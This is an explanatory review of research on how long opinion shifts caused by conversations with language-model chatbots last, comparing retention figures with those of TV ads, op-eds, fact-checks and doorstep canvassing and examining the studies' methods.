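# How long attitude shifts caused by conversations with language models persist

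## What does it mean for a change of attitude to last?

A language model is a computer program that has learned to write text from very large amounts of existing text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that people talk to. Researchers have found that a single conversation with one, often shorter than 15 minutes, can shift people's opinions on political issues, conspiracy theories and moral questions. Researchers who study persistence measure how much of that shift remains days, weeks or months later. They also study what happens to people who talk to a chatbot repeatedly, as many now do. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of people who used a chatbot over several sessions, cites surveys in which around a quarter of US adults and over half of UK adults report using AI daily.

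In this research, an attitude is a person's evaluation of a policy, person, group or claim. Researchers usually measure it by asking participants how much they agree with a statement, such as "The government should build more nuclear power stations", on a scale from 0 to 100. A change of attitude is then a change in their rating. This is a fairly narrow view of changing one's mind, since it leaves out people's reasons and what they go on to do, but most of the evidence comes in this form.

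### The standard experiment

Most studies follow one design with small variations. A very large example is the work of Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, who ran three experiments with 76,977 participants in the UK. The steps go like this:

1. Participants pass a short writing test, give their consent and some details about themselves, and receive one political issue at random.
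2. They rate their agreement with three statements about that issue, each from 0 to 100, and explain their view in their own words.
3. A computer assigns them at random to a treatment group or a control group. In the treatment group, a chatbot has instructions to persuade them of a particular stance. In the control group, nobody tries to persuade them.
4. They have their conversation. The persuasive ones ran for between two and ten turns, and on average lasted seven turns and nine minutes.
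5. Everyone rates the same statements again, straight away.
6. Some time later (a month, in this case, and only for the first of the three experiments) the researchers invite people back and ask them the same questions once more.

Step 6 is the follow-up, a later survey of the same participants with no new persuasion from the researchers in between. Many persuasion experiments stop at step 5, and among those that continue, the wait varies a good deal. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed up with participants five to ten months after they had talked to an AI or a human persuader.

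The random assignment in step 3 matters most because people who would choose to argue with a chatbot about immigration probably differ from people who wouldn't. Comparing them would mix the effect of the chat with the differences between the people. Random assignment instead produces two groups that, with enough participants, start out alike on average, so a gap that opens between them afterwards comes from the conversation.

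Studies include a control group because people's answers can change without persuasion. People who rate a policy, write a paragraph about it and rate it again often give a slightly different number, and over a month the news they read can also change their answers. In many studies the control group also chats with a model, but about an unrelated topic, so the groups differ mainly in whether the model argued with them. Hackenburg and Wagner's team used a neutral, non-political topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had the control group discuss their impressions of autumn.

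The size of the measured effect depends on what the control group does. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories in the days after the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk. Belief fell by about 7.5 points on a 0 to 100 scale compared with people who had an unrelated chat. It fell by about 6.5 points compared with people who read a list of known facts, and this second comparison measures what the conversation adds to reading the facts.

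### Persuasion effect, retention and decay

The persuasion effect is the average attitude in the treatment group minus the average attitude in the control group.

Suppose both groups start with an average rating of 50 for nuclear power. Right after the chats, the treatment group averages 62 and the control group 52, so the persuasion effect is 10 percentage points (pp), or 10 points on the 0 to 100 scale. That is a realistic size, since Hackenburg and colleagues found an average of 9.4 pp across the conditions they tested in 2025. A month later, after some news about power cuts, the treatment group averages 59 and the control group 55, so the effect is now 4 pp.

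Retention is the effect at follow-up divided by the effect right after the conversation:

retention = (59 − 55) / (62 − 52) = 4 / 10 = 40%

Decay is the shrinking of the effect, here by 6 pp, or 60% of what there was at the start.

The control group matters as much in the second survey as in the first. A month after the chat, the treatment group was still 9 points above its starting place, but the control group had risen 5 points without the chatbot, so 5 of those 9 points had nothing to do with it. Somebody who looked only at the treatment group, which was up 12 points after the chat, would wrongly conclude that three quarters of the change had survived.

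The two effects also have to be measured in the same people, or the ratio would compare the effect on one group with the effect on another. Hackenburg and Tappin's team estimated persistence using only participants who had answered both surveys.

Retention can come out above 100% or below zero because it is a ratio of two estimates, each with some error. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested whether a conversation with an AI can make people more willing to admit that they might be wrong. It defines retention in the same way and reports a ratio of 1.02 after two weeks. The sensible reading is that the researchers detected no decay, not that the effect grew by 2%.

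Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their effects into standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) of a set of answers is, roughly, how far a typical answer lies from the average. A shift of a few points is therefore larger, relative to the ordinary differences between people, when their answers are close together than when they are spread out. In the Kirk experiment, the chatbot's effect on the conspiracy theory that participants had put into their own words was about 7.5 points, or 0.37 SD, because the SD of the answers was about 20 points. On a general question about whether there had been a cover-up, the SD was about 26 points, so an effect of nearly the same number of points was only 0.29 SD.

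Retention doesn't depend on the unit, as long as both effects are measured in the same one. If the SD in the nuclear example is 25 points, the effect falls from 0.40 SD to 0.16 SD, and retention is still 40%.

### What an average hides about individuals

Retention of 40% describes a group average. It is very tempting to turn it into a statement about people, and the conversion doesn't work. Take ten people in the treatment group, and suppose (for simplicity) that the chat moved each of them by exactly ten points. Here are two ways in which the average could fall to four:

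| | Right after the chat | A month later, if everyone keeps part | A month later, if a few keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of persons 1 to 4 | +10 | +4 | +10 |
| Each of persons 5 to 10 | +10 | +4 | 0 |
| Average effect | +10 | +4 | +4 |
| Average retention | | 40% | 40% |
| People with any of the change left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| People with all of the change left | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

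The average would also be four if seven people kept all ten points and three ended up ten points in the opposite direction from where they started, perhaps because they looked things up afterwards and got annoyed. A retention of 40% could therefore mean that everyone is still somewhat persuaded, that seven in ten are fully persuaded, or that four in ten are.

Researchers can't tell from one person's answers whether a conversation's effect on her lasted. The effect is the difference between the rating she gave and the rating she would have given if no one had tried to persuade her, and nobody observes that second rating. Researchers can estimate it from a control group, but only on average. For example, a woman might give a rating of 50 before she talks to a chatbot, 60 just after, and 54 later. She may have kept four points of the chatbot's effect, or she may have lost all of it and moved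 up to 54 for another reason, such as power cuts.

In *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments*, Liu, Senn and Howard (2025) object to trials of Alzheimer's drugs that count "responders", patients whose scores pass some threshold. They simulate a trial in which the drug gives every patient the same half-point benefit. The share of patients who cross the threshold still differs between the drug and placebo groups, which could easily mislead a reader into thinking that the drug worked for some patients and failed for others. To learn about individuals, they argue, researchers would have to give each patient both the drug and the placebo, repeatedly and in random order. Persuasion researchers can't easily do the same, because participants can't unhear an argument.

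The spread of scores offers a weaker clue. Liu and colleagues allow that if a treatment affects people very unequally, scores may vary more in the treatment group than in the control group. In the nuclear example, though, the spread would barely change. If the SD were 25 points, a lasting effect of ten points on four people in ten and none on the rest would raise it to about 25.5. Detecting that reliably in the raw ratings would take tens of thousands of participants, although subtracting each person's starting rating helps by removing much of the ordinary spread. Comparing kinds of people is easier. With enough men and women in a study, researchers can test whether the effect lasts longer in one sex than in the other, but the result is again a pair of averages.

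Retention of 40% means that 40% of the average immediate effect remained, but this sort of figure is often misread as the share of people who stayed persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2025 that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o was still there after a month. A news summary, quoted in a commentary on Temple Law School's website, described this as participants who "retained their changed opinions 36% to 42% of the time". Scientific American, describing a different experiment in which people rated their preference between presidential candidates from 0 to 100, wrote that a month later "many participants still felt persuaded". That may be true, but we can't work out how many people stayed persuaded from an average shift on a rating scale.

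The phrase "stayed persuaded" also suggests that people changed sides, but there can be a persuasion effect even if nobody did. Someone whose support for nuclear power rises from 30 to 40 on a 0-to-100 scale is still against it.

Researchers sometimes count people instead of scale points. Velez and colleagues tested one openly persuasive chat about universal basic income, a policy under which the government pays everyone a regular sum. They counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in favour and any other answer as a vote against. By that measure, the chat produced a swing of 21 percentage points towards the chatbot's side. This figure is a share of people, so it isn't equivalent to 21 points on a 0 to 100 attitude scale. On the researchers' full five-point attitude scale, the same chat moved the average by about half a point, or 0.36 SD. The 21 points are also a difference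 between two groups. Some people may have switched away from the chatbot's side, in which case more than 21 in 100 switched to it.

### Fading between conversations, or building up

In the standard experiment, participants have one conversation with the researchers' chatbot and don't talk to it again. In ordinary use, people return to the same assistant, often daily, and small shifts could then develop in either of two ways.

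Attitude shifts could fade between conversations as news, friends and old habits of thought return the person to their earlier view, leaving little for the next conversation on the subject to add to. The subject may also never come up again. Velez and colleagues point out that few users ever raise any given political topic with a chatbot, and that if a chatbot keeps raising one unprompted, users may notice and use it less.

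Shifts could also build up if each new conversation adds to what remains of the last shift. Familiarity with the chatbot might contribute to this. *Tailored to you* found that participants in every group rated the chatbot as more competent and more useful over successive sessions, and felt closer to it. Finding a chatbot useful is not the same as adopting its opinions, but trust could plausibly lead from one to the other, and an experiment with a single chat and an unfamiliar chatbot would miss this. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose 2026 follow-up found that effects had shrunk a great deal within months, leave it to future work to determine whether repeated conversations sustain the effects or compound them.

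Which of the two happens depends partly on how much of a shift lasts and partly on how often persuasive conversations occur. If 40% of a shift survives a month, a person who hears the same case every day is in a very different position from one who hears it once a year.

Someone who judges a model's risk from ratings collected minutes after one chat knows the initial shift (the 10 in the invented example), but not how much of it will remain (the 4) or how many more chats will follow. The same ratings could come from a model whose influence is mostly gone by the next month or from one whose influence grows with every week of use.

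## How fast did persuasion fade before chatbots?

*How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) reviews laboratory experiments from the 1960s and 1970s, most of which found that changes of opinion faded within a few days or weeks. Psychologists tried to make these changes last by repeating the message, having people write out their reactions to it and, in one case, delivering it in a "gruff and stern" voice. According to *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025), the generally accepted view is still that the effects of a single exposure to partisan media fade quickly.

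That expectation is about right for television advertising. It is wrong for some other kinds of persuasion.

### Television advertising

*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment run with Rick Perry's 2006 campaign for re-election as governor of Texas. In 18 media markets (areas that share the same local television stations), the researchers randomly chose the week Perry's ads started and how much airtime they got. The main ad showed landscapes, schools and doctors' offices while Perry talked about being proud of Texas. Interviewers telephoned about 1,000 registered voters a day and asked which candidate they preferred, without mentioning the ads.

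Television ads raised Perry's standing by an average of 4.73 percentage points in the weeks they aired, according to J-PAL's summary *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*. Their effect on opinion the following week was −0.17 points, effectively zero. J-PAL calculates that a five-point shift cost the campaign less than five dollars per voter, but the shift didn't last until the March primary.

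Hill and colleagues studied much larger amounts of advertising, but without random assignment. They surveyed different people on different days and matched each person to the ads that had run in their media market over the previous 42 days. If last night's ads move people's answers more than last month's ads do, the difference shows how much of the older ads' effect has faded. This estimates much the same thing as retention, although measuring retention strictly would require surveying the same people twice.

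Among roughly 12,000 respondents during the 2000 presidential election, the effect of an ad halved in about four days, and between 5% and 10% of it remained after six weeks. Among 3,002 respondents in five states during the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, the effect halved within one or two days, and researchers could not detect it after about five days.

The presidential figures don't fit a steady rate of loss. If half of the remaining effect had disappeared every four days, less than 0.1% would have been left after six weeks, about a hundredth of what Hill and colleagues found. The effect must have dropped quickly at first and then much more slowly. The half-life therefore depends heavily on the curve that researchers fit to the data. An exponential curve, in which the same proportion disappears every day, gave a half-life of 11 days, while a power curve, which falls steeply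 and then flattens, gave 2 days. The team preferred the curves that flatten because they fitted slightly better and agreed with a cruder comparison of recent and older ads, which didn't depend on the choice of curve.

Some of the apparent effect of the ads could be due to volunteers, because campaigns phone people and knock on doors in the same places and at the same time as they advertise. The researchers adjusted for this as well as they could. They also found no effect of the ads on the about 7% of respondents in 2000 who never watched television news. Both that result and the agreement with the Texas experiment are reassuring.

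Larger effects didn't last longer. Hill and colleagues simulated a campaign in which viewers see one candidate's ads twice a day and the opponent's once. The same-day shift in lower-level races was about 2.5 points, five times the shift in a presidential race. But after six weeks, the candidate's total gain on election day was nearly the same, at 2.6 points in the lower-level races and 2.9 in the presidential race, because the older presidential ads still had some effect. The same-day effect alone would therefore have been a poor guide to which ads mattered more over the whole campaign.

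Persuasion that fades fast can still do harm if people act before it fades. In county voting returns from 2000, each viewing of an ad the day before the election had about 28 times as much impact as a viewing in the preceding six weeks. Hill and colleagues conclude that campaigns in lower-level races can win votes temporarily but not lastingly. When Meg Whitman ran for governor of California in 2010, she spent $140 million, mostly on summer advertising, while her opponent spent $25 million. She led until mid-September and then lost soundly.

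### Opinion pieces and fact-checks

Reading an article is more like talking with a chatbot than watching a campaign ad is, because it takes several minutes of attention and gives people reasons. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) recruited 3,567 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. They randomly gave each person one of five published opinion pieces or nothing to read. All five pieces argued for libertarian positions, such as a flat income tax or vouchers for veterans' health care. Two of the researchers worked at the Cato Institute, the libertarian think tank whose scholars had written most of the pieces. Participants answered questions about all five topics straight after reading, 10 days later and 30 days later.

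Each piece moved its readers by 0.43 to 0.92 points on a seven-point scale and had little effect on their views on the other topics. Coppock (2017) reports in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* that 52.1% of the effect remained after 10 days and 50.0% after 30.

Half the effect faded in the first ten days and almost none in the next twenty. The researchers had expected it to keep shrinking. If it had kept halving every ten days, an eighth would have been left at the end of the month. To test whether people were just remembering and repeating their earlier answers, the researchers gave half of those who returned for the second survey an extra article to distract them, but it made no real difference. Attrition doesn't seem to explain the result either, since 69% of participants answered the last survey and the rates were similar across the groups.

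Coppock and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 2,200 journalists, congressional staff, academics and other people who work in or around politics. These readers' views shifted less at first, but about half of the shift also remained after ten days.

Fact-checks have had less lasting effects. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers gave several thousand people in the United States and Great Britain either four unrelated articles or four that debunked false claims about COVID-19, such as that antibiotics cure it and that the Chinese government created the virus as a weapon. Straight afterwards, people who had read the fact-checks rated the claims as less accurate than the others did, by 0.23 points in the US and 0.25 points in Britain on a four-point scale. By the next survey, about a month later in the US and two months later in Britain, the difference was no longer detectable.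 That doesn't show the effect was gone, because the margins of error allow for about a quarter of it to have survived in the US and about a third in Britain. People were also hearing about the virus constantly, which may have made the effect unusually hard to sustain.

*Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, a panel study of climate messages with 2,588 participants, falls between these results. A single message kept 32% of its effect after one week. The paper reports that 6% to 8% of "individuals" remained persuaded after eight weeks, which probably means that 6% to 8% of the average effect remained.

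### Conversations on the doorstep

*Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) tested a conversation of about ten minutes, roughly as long as those in many chatbot experiments. Canvassers from two LGBT organisations knocked on voters' doors in Miami unannounced. They asked voters for their views on a local law protecting transgender people from discrimination and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. Then they asked each voter to talk about a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people might have similar experiences. Canvassers talked to a control group about recycling.

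The recycling visits let the researchers compare only voters who came to the door, since most people don't open the door to a canvasser and those who do may be unusual. Of the 1,825 voters assigned to one visit or the other, 501 came to the door. The researchers then sent them online surveys, disguised as a general opinion poll, after 3 days, 3 weeks, 6 weeks and 3 months. Between 385 and 429 people answered each survey.

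In all four surveys, people who had talked about transgender people were more accepting of them than people who had talked about recycling. The difference was about 10 points on a "feeling thermometer", which asks how warmly people feel towards a group. That is a large difference for a ten-minute conversation, given that Americans' warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012.

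The study can't show that 100% of the effect lasted, because the first survey came three days after the visit and nobody knows how large the effect was when the canvasser left. In Hill and colleagues' lower-level races, most of an ad's effect would have faded within three days. If the conversations had lost half their effect in the first two days and kept the rest for three months, the survey results would look the same. Broockman and Kalla also warn that estimates from different surveys aren't strictly comparable, because the group of people who answered changed slightly each time.

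The results on the law itself are less clear. The two groups supported it equally after 3 days and after 3 weeks. The researchers suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know what "transgender" meant, so they added a definition to the question in the six-week survey, and the groups then differed by 0.36 points on a scale from −3 to +3. Calculating retention from these answers alone would make the effect seem to grow from zero.

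The same survey also compared the effects of a conversation and a short video. The researchers showed everyone one of three real attack ads against laws of this kind, and support fell immediately in both groups. Support had recovered from the ad by the three-month survey. The gap in support between the groups was still 0.30 points, although with so few people this was only just distinguishable from zero.

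Political persuasion doesn't always last as long as it did in Kalla and Broockman's study of a ten-minute conversation, which still had an effect after three months. In *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading*, the same researchers summarise their work on how election campaigns ordinarily try to win voters over. They warn campaigns not to be fooled by encouraging results early in a race, because voters have often forgotten the early persuasion by election day.

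### Is there a normal rate?

The table lists the main results. Most of the percentages come from randomised experiments, but those for the 2000 and 2006 national surveys don't.

| Form of persuasion | Delay | Share of the initial effect left |
|---|---|---|
| TV ads, Texas governor's race | The following week | About 0% |
| TV ads, races for governor, Senate and House, 2006 | 1 to 2 days | 50% |
| | More than about 5 days | None detectable |
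| TV ads, presidential race, 2000 | About 4 days | 50% |
| | 6 weeks | 5% to 10% |
| One message about climate change | 1 week | 32% |
| | 8 weeks | 6% to 8% |
| COVID-19 fact-checks, US | About 1 month | None detectable (at most about 25%) |
| COVID-19 fact-checks, Britain | About 2 months | None detectable (at most about 35%) |
| Newspaper opinion pieces | 10 days | 52% |
| | 30 days | 50% |
| Doorstep conversation about transgender people | 3 months | Effect still present, share unknown |
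| Ordinary campaign contact | By election day | Often gone, no share given |

Some of this spread must come from differences in method. The Texas researchers asked about voting, while Coppock and colleagues asked about policies. Ads also reach people who are only half watching, whereas experimenters pay people to read. With the same kind of participants and the same delay, all of these effects might fade at a similar rate.

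Coppock's 2017 paper brings together 18 experiments, some new and most repeats of other researchers' work. Fifteen used participants from Mechanical Turk, and all had a second survey about ten days after the first. On average, 44% of the initial effect remained. But people who read evidence about whether the death penalty deters crime kept 93% of their shift, those who watched videos about the minimum wage kept 62%, and those who learned what most economists thought about a policy kept 15%. Wording a question about gun control to stress either public safety or individual rights had a strong effect at first and no detectable effect ten days later. The effects of new information tended to last longer than those of a change in emphasis, and the size of the initial effect did not predict how much of it would last.

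Even within a narrow category such as news stories, persuasion fades at different rates. Coppock describes an experiment on hog farm regulation in which two opposing news stories moved their readers 24.1 percentage points apart, and the gap was 25.2 points three weeks later. In another, news coverage that presented European Union enlargement as a strategic game raised people's cynicism about politics by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, but the difference was only 0.02 points a week later.

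The average of 44% is therefore not much use as a forecast. It also describes persuasion that worked, since Coppock chose many of the experiments for their large, clear immediate effects. Someone who has measured only the immediate effect of a new message, and wants to take a decay rate from earlier research, could defend almost any figure between zero and 90% after ten days.

### Are chatbot effects unusually durable?

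Researchers often describe the effects of talking to a language model as durable. For example, *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work as showing that a short dialogue with a language model "can durably reduce conspiracy beliefs". Whether these effects last unusually long depends on what they are compared with.

Hackenburg and Tappin's team found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. The effect of a television ad for a candidate for governor is gone within a week. Newspaper opinion pieces kept slightly more of their effect than the GPT-4o conversations did, with 50% remaining after a month.

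The opinion pieces are the fairer comparison with chatbots because, in both cases, paid participants spent a few minutes reading arguments about a policy and then rated their views. The immediate effects were also similar in size. A seven-point scale has six steps, so the opinion pieces' shift of 0.43 to 0.92 points is roughly 7 to 15 pp on a scale from 0 to 100, and the chatbots in the 2025 experiments averaged 9.4 pp. The experiments took place in different countries, years apart and on different issues, so the gap between about 40% and 50% shouldn't be taken as evidence that the effects of articles last longer, but it also gives no reason to think that the effects of chatbots do.

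Some effects of chatbots also fade about as fast as those of advertising. Lira Luttges and colleagues had Democrats talk to a chatbot that played a typical Republican, while a control group chatted with one about cats and dogs. Immediately afterwards, the first group felt warmer towards Republicans by 0.46 SD. A week later the difference was 0.05 SD, or 11% of the original effect, and the researchers couldn't distinguish it from zero. When they pooled these results with those of an earlier experiment, 0.12 SD was left, or about a quarter. The canvassers in Miami had also used one short conversation to change how people felt about a group, and their effect was still there three months later. The groups and the conversations were very different, so this doesn't prove that humans are better at producing lasting change.

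The political results so far reasonably support describing chatbot persuasion as more durable than most television advertising. Claiming that it is more durable than human persuasion would require evidence from an experiment in which people and chatbots argue about the same issues and participants answer the same questions after the same delay, as when Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against professional canvassers and champion debaters in 2026.

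## How much of a political shift is left weeks or months after one conversation?

The clearest evidence comes from two British follow-ups on policy views. About two fifths of the average shift remained after a month in one, and about a seventh after five to ten months in the other. In an American follow-up on presidential candidates, researchers reported that about a third remained after six weeks, but their method could produce a similar figure even if none of the shift had lasted. Researchers also found no clear sign that people whom an AI had talked into giving to charity were still more generous months later.

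### Policy views after one month

In the first of their three 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues held two rounds of conversations and surveyed people again a month later. Among people who had talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 36% of the average effect remained from the first round and 42% from the second.

In chat 1, the researchers wanted to know whether larger models are more persuasive, so they tested 13 models of very different sizes. They used only ten policy positions, from opinion polls on subjects such as healthcare, housing and immigration, and chose ones with moderate public support so that people's ratings had room to move. In chat 2, they wanted a large and varied collection of conversations for training more persuasive models. They drew the topics from a list of nearly 700 positions, and everyone who had a persuasive conversation talked to GPT-4o.

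The similar result from the much longer list suggests that the ten hand-picked positions weren't unusual. The small gap between 36% and 42% probably isn't worth interpreting. Both figures have a reported p-value below 0.001, which means that results this strong would be very unlikely if the whole effect had disappeared. This is good evidence that some of the effect remained, but it doesn't narrow down how much.

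The shift that remained was probably about 4 percentage points. In the study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than a 200-word message that the same model wrote. This implies that the conversation's immediate effect was about 10 points, and the two fifths that remained would be about 4 points.

These retention figures cover only GPT-4o. Some of the other 12 models in chat 1 were much less persuasive, and the figures don't show whether those models' smaller effects lasted as well.

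### Candidate preference after six weeks

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,306 Americans about two months before the 2024 presidential election. Participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). Each named the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them in a candidate, then discussed it for about eight minutes with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for Harris or for Trump.

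No group had a neutral chat, so the effect here is the gap between the two groups. That gap was about 3 points right after the conversation, or 2.98 points (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.83) without the 65 people who failed an attention check. If the two chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved people by only about 1.5 points.

After 30 to 63 days (41 on average), 1,936 of the participants answered the questions again. The simplest way to measure what remained is to compare the two groups again. The gap was 26% of its original size, or less than one point, and the researchers couldn't distinguish it from zero.

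Lin and colleagues had expected this difficulty, because a small effect that has shrunk is hard to detect in a smaller sample. They had therefore preregistered a different method, meaning that they committed to it publicly before they had the data. It uses each person's own changes:

change from first rating to follow-up = a + b × (change from first rating to just after the chat) + c × (first rating)

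The researchers interpret b as the share of the immediate change that remained, so it would be 1 if people kept all of it and 0 if they lost all of it. They added the last term, which was not in the preregistered version, to guard against a statistical artefact. They estimated b at 0.34 (CI 0.23 to 0.44), which is the source of the "about a third" figure. When they assumed that everyone who didn't return had lost the whole effect, the estimate fell to 0.25 (CI 0.17 to 0.33).

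This method is flawed because ratings also change without persuasion. Suppose a woman whose settled view is 60 carelessly marks 56 before the chat, then 60 after it and 60 again six weeks later. In the equation, she counts as having moved four points and kept all four. A man with the same settled view who marks 60, then carelessly 64, then 60 counts as having moved four points and lost them all. If the chatbots had persuaded nobody and all the changes were slips like these, the two cases would be about equally common, and b would come out at about 0.5. Adjusting for the first rating hardly alters this.

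A b of 0.34 doesn't show that a third of the persuasion lasted, because b could be about the same even if none of it did. This would happen if slips in people's ratings made up about two thirds of the variation in their immediate changes, and the rest was real persuasion that had since vanished. A comparison group that had a neutral chat would have shown how much ratings move without persuasion.

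The researchers acknowledge that their analysis is correlational. They argue that other influences are unlikely to have distorted it, because only about eight minutes separated the first two ratings. Events in people's lives are unlikely to have changed their minds in that time, but the short gap doesn't rule out a slip in the first rating. The researchers also tested the method on simulated data, where it detected lasting effects far more often than a direct comparison of the groups did. However, the chatbot caused every difference between the first two ratings in those simulations, so they didn't test how slips would affect the results.

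Participants also said whom they would vote for if the election were held that day, and their answers suggest that the problem occurs in practice. The table shows the percentage-point difference between the two groups in support for each candidate.

| | Gap right after the chat | Gap at follow-up | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would vote for Harris | 3.06 (CI 1.75 to 4.37) | 2.97 (CI 0.44 to 5.50) | 0.50 |
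| Would vote for Trump | 2.22 (CI 1.01 to 3.42) | 0.04 (CI −2.55 to 2.64) | 0.63 |

Going by the gaps, nearly all of the effect on Harris's vote remained and almost none of the effect on Trump's did, yet b is higher for Trump. The intervals at follow-up are too wide for either gap to be a reliable guide to retention, and the interval for Trump includes the full original effect. Still, if b were a good measure of how much persuasion lasted, one would hope it agreed more closely with the gaps.

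In the published review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, as the paper was then called, one of *Nature*'s referees also pointed out that the researchers had measured no real behaviour, such as turnout or donations. The researchers replied that they had debriefed participants before election day to avoid influencing the actual vote. The debriefing included telling participants that the chatbot had instructions to persuade them.

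The same referee twice asked the researchers to correct for the number of tests in the paper, since anyone who runs dozens of tests will get some positive results by luck. They at first considered this unnecessary but later did it. After the correction, the estimates of b were still clearly above zero, while the lasting effect on Harris's vote was right at the usual cut-off for statistical significance.

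Another referee observed that a move from 100 to 98 is unlikely to change anyone's vote. In reply, the researchers cited the results of the voting question, on which the chatbots had shifted people's immediate answers by about two percentage points.

In their signed review, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu wrote that the simulation-based modelling was "a bit more advanced than we are comfortable fully evaluating" and suggested that a statistical expert look at it. The researchers replied that they had updated their online files to make the results easier to reproduce.

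The direct comparison is more reliable, and it suggests that perhaps a quarter of a three-point gap remained after six weeks, and possibly none. The same team ran experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, where the immediate effects were two to three times as large. A lasting effect would have been easier to detect there, but the persistence figures come only from the United States.

### Charitable giving after four and a half months

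In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited back everyone they had tried to persuade in their four experiments comparing AI with human experts, along with the control groups. In the most recent experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or to an AI that discussed a neutral topic. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity.

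The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group (CI 16.6 to 26.0), and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence (CI 1.5 to 11.6). Most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts, though it also persuaded slightly more people to give something.

About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and decided again how much of it to give. The researchers could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers. People who had talked to the AI gave 1.4 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser (CI −2.2 to 5.0). The AI's original lead was 14.7 pence, so the data rule out more than about a third of it lasting.

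Even so, people may not have gone back to their earlier opinion of the charity. Someone might still believe that Save the Children does excellent work but feel that she has already given. A second donation is a new choice, whereas people in the attitude surveys answer the same question again.

Even if the effect fades, the charity keeps the first donation, just as a campaign keeps the votes that its last-minute ads have won.

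### Policy views after five to ten months

The other three experiments in the 2026 series covered ten British policy positions. The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all instructed to argue by providing information. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to champion debaters. Of the 4,055 participants, 2,782 rated their attitudes again, typically ten months later in the first two experiments and five months later in the third, which involved professional canvassers.

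| | Effect right after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp (CI 0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp (CI −1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |
| AI's lead over humans | 5.6 pp | 1.5 pp (CI 0.5 to 2.4) | 27% |

The AI's effect was still detectable, but 11 of the original 12.9 points had disappeared. On average, someone whom the AI had moved from 50 to 63 would have been back at about 52. An effect is detectable when its confidence interval excludes zero, which depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the effect. With a quarter as many participants, the interval would have been about twice as wide, and the remaining 1.9 points would have been indistinguishable from zero.

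Some of the human persuaders' effect may have lasted. If the immediate effects in the table are roughly right, the confidence intervals are consistent with the AI having kept 3% to 26% of its effect and the humans 0% to 26% of theirs. The researchers conclude only that the AI kept at least as large a share as the humans did.

The AI's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5 mainly because both effects faded. If two effects each lose the same proportion, the gap between them loses that proportion too. If the AI and human effects had both kept 14% of their original size, the lead would have fallen to about 0.8 points, which is within the confidence interval for the measured lead. The smaller lead can be explained without supposing that people became suspicious of what a machine had told them, and the researchers hadn't told them whether they were talking to one.

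The researchers could detect the AI's lead over humans but not the effect of the humans themselves, probably because the control group was small. The first two experiments had only 1,547 neutral conversations, against 4,212 with human persuaders and 6,489 with an AI writing at full speed. The control group's average is therefore less certain, and so is any effect measured against it. A comparison between AI and human persuaders doesn't depend on the control group in the same way.

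Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered the original experiments but not this follow-up. Researchers who choose an analysis after seeing their data can end up, even unintentionally, with the one that gives the most interesting answer. Here they had little room for that, because they reused the original statistical models and changed only the outcome variable. Still, the lower end of the interval for the AI's effect is 0.4 points, and a result that close to zero would be more convincing if they had preregistered the analysis. The finding that most of the effect disappeared is much more robust.

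The follow-up also doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of a single conversation. Participants could return for several sessions and had about four conversations each on average. Each session within an experiment covered a different policy, but people who joined more than one experiment could discuss the same policy again. If they did, their later rating reflects more than one conversation about it.

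### Does the effect level off after a month?

The British results suggest that a chatbot's effect keeps fading after the first few weeks, whereas the effect of newspaper opinion pieces hardly changed between the tenth day and the thirtieth. In the 2025 experiment, 36% to 42% of the chatbot effect remained after a month. If the effect had settled at that level, the 2026 follow-up should have found about 5 points left of the original 12.9. The remaining effect was 1.9 points, and the top of the confidence interval was only 3.3.

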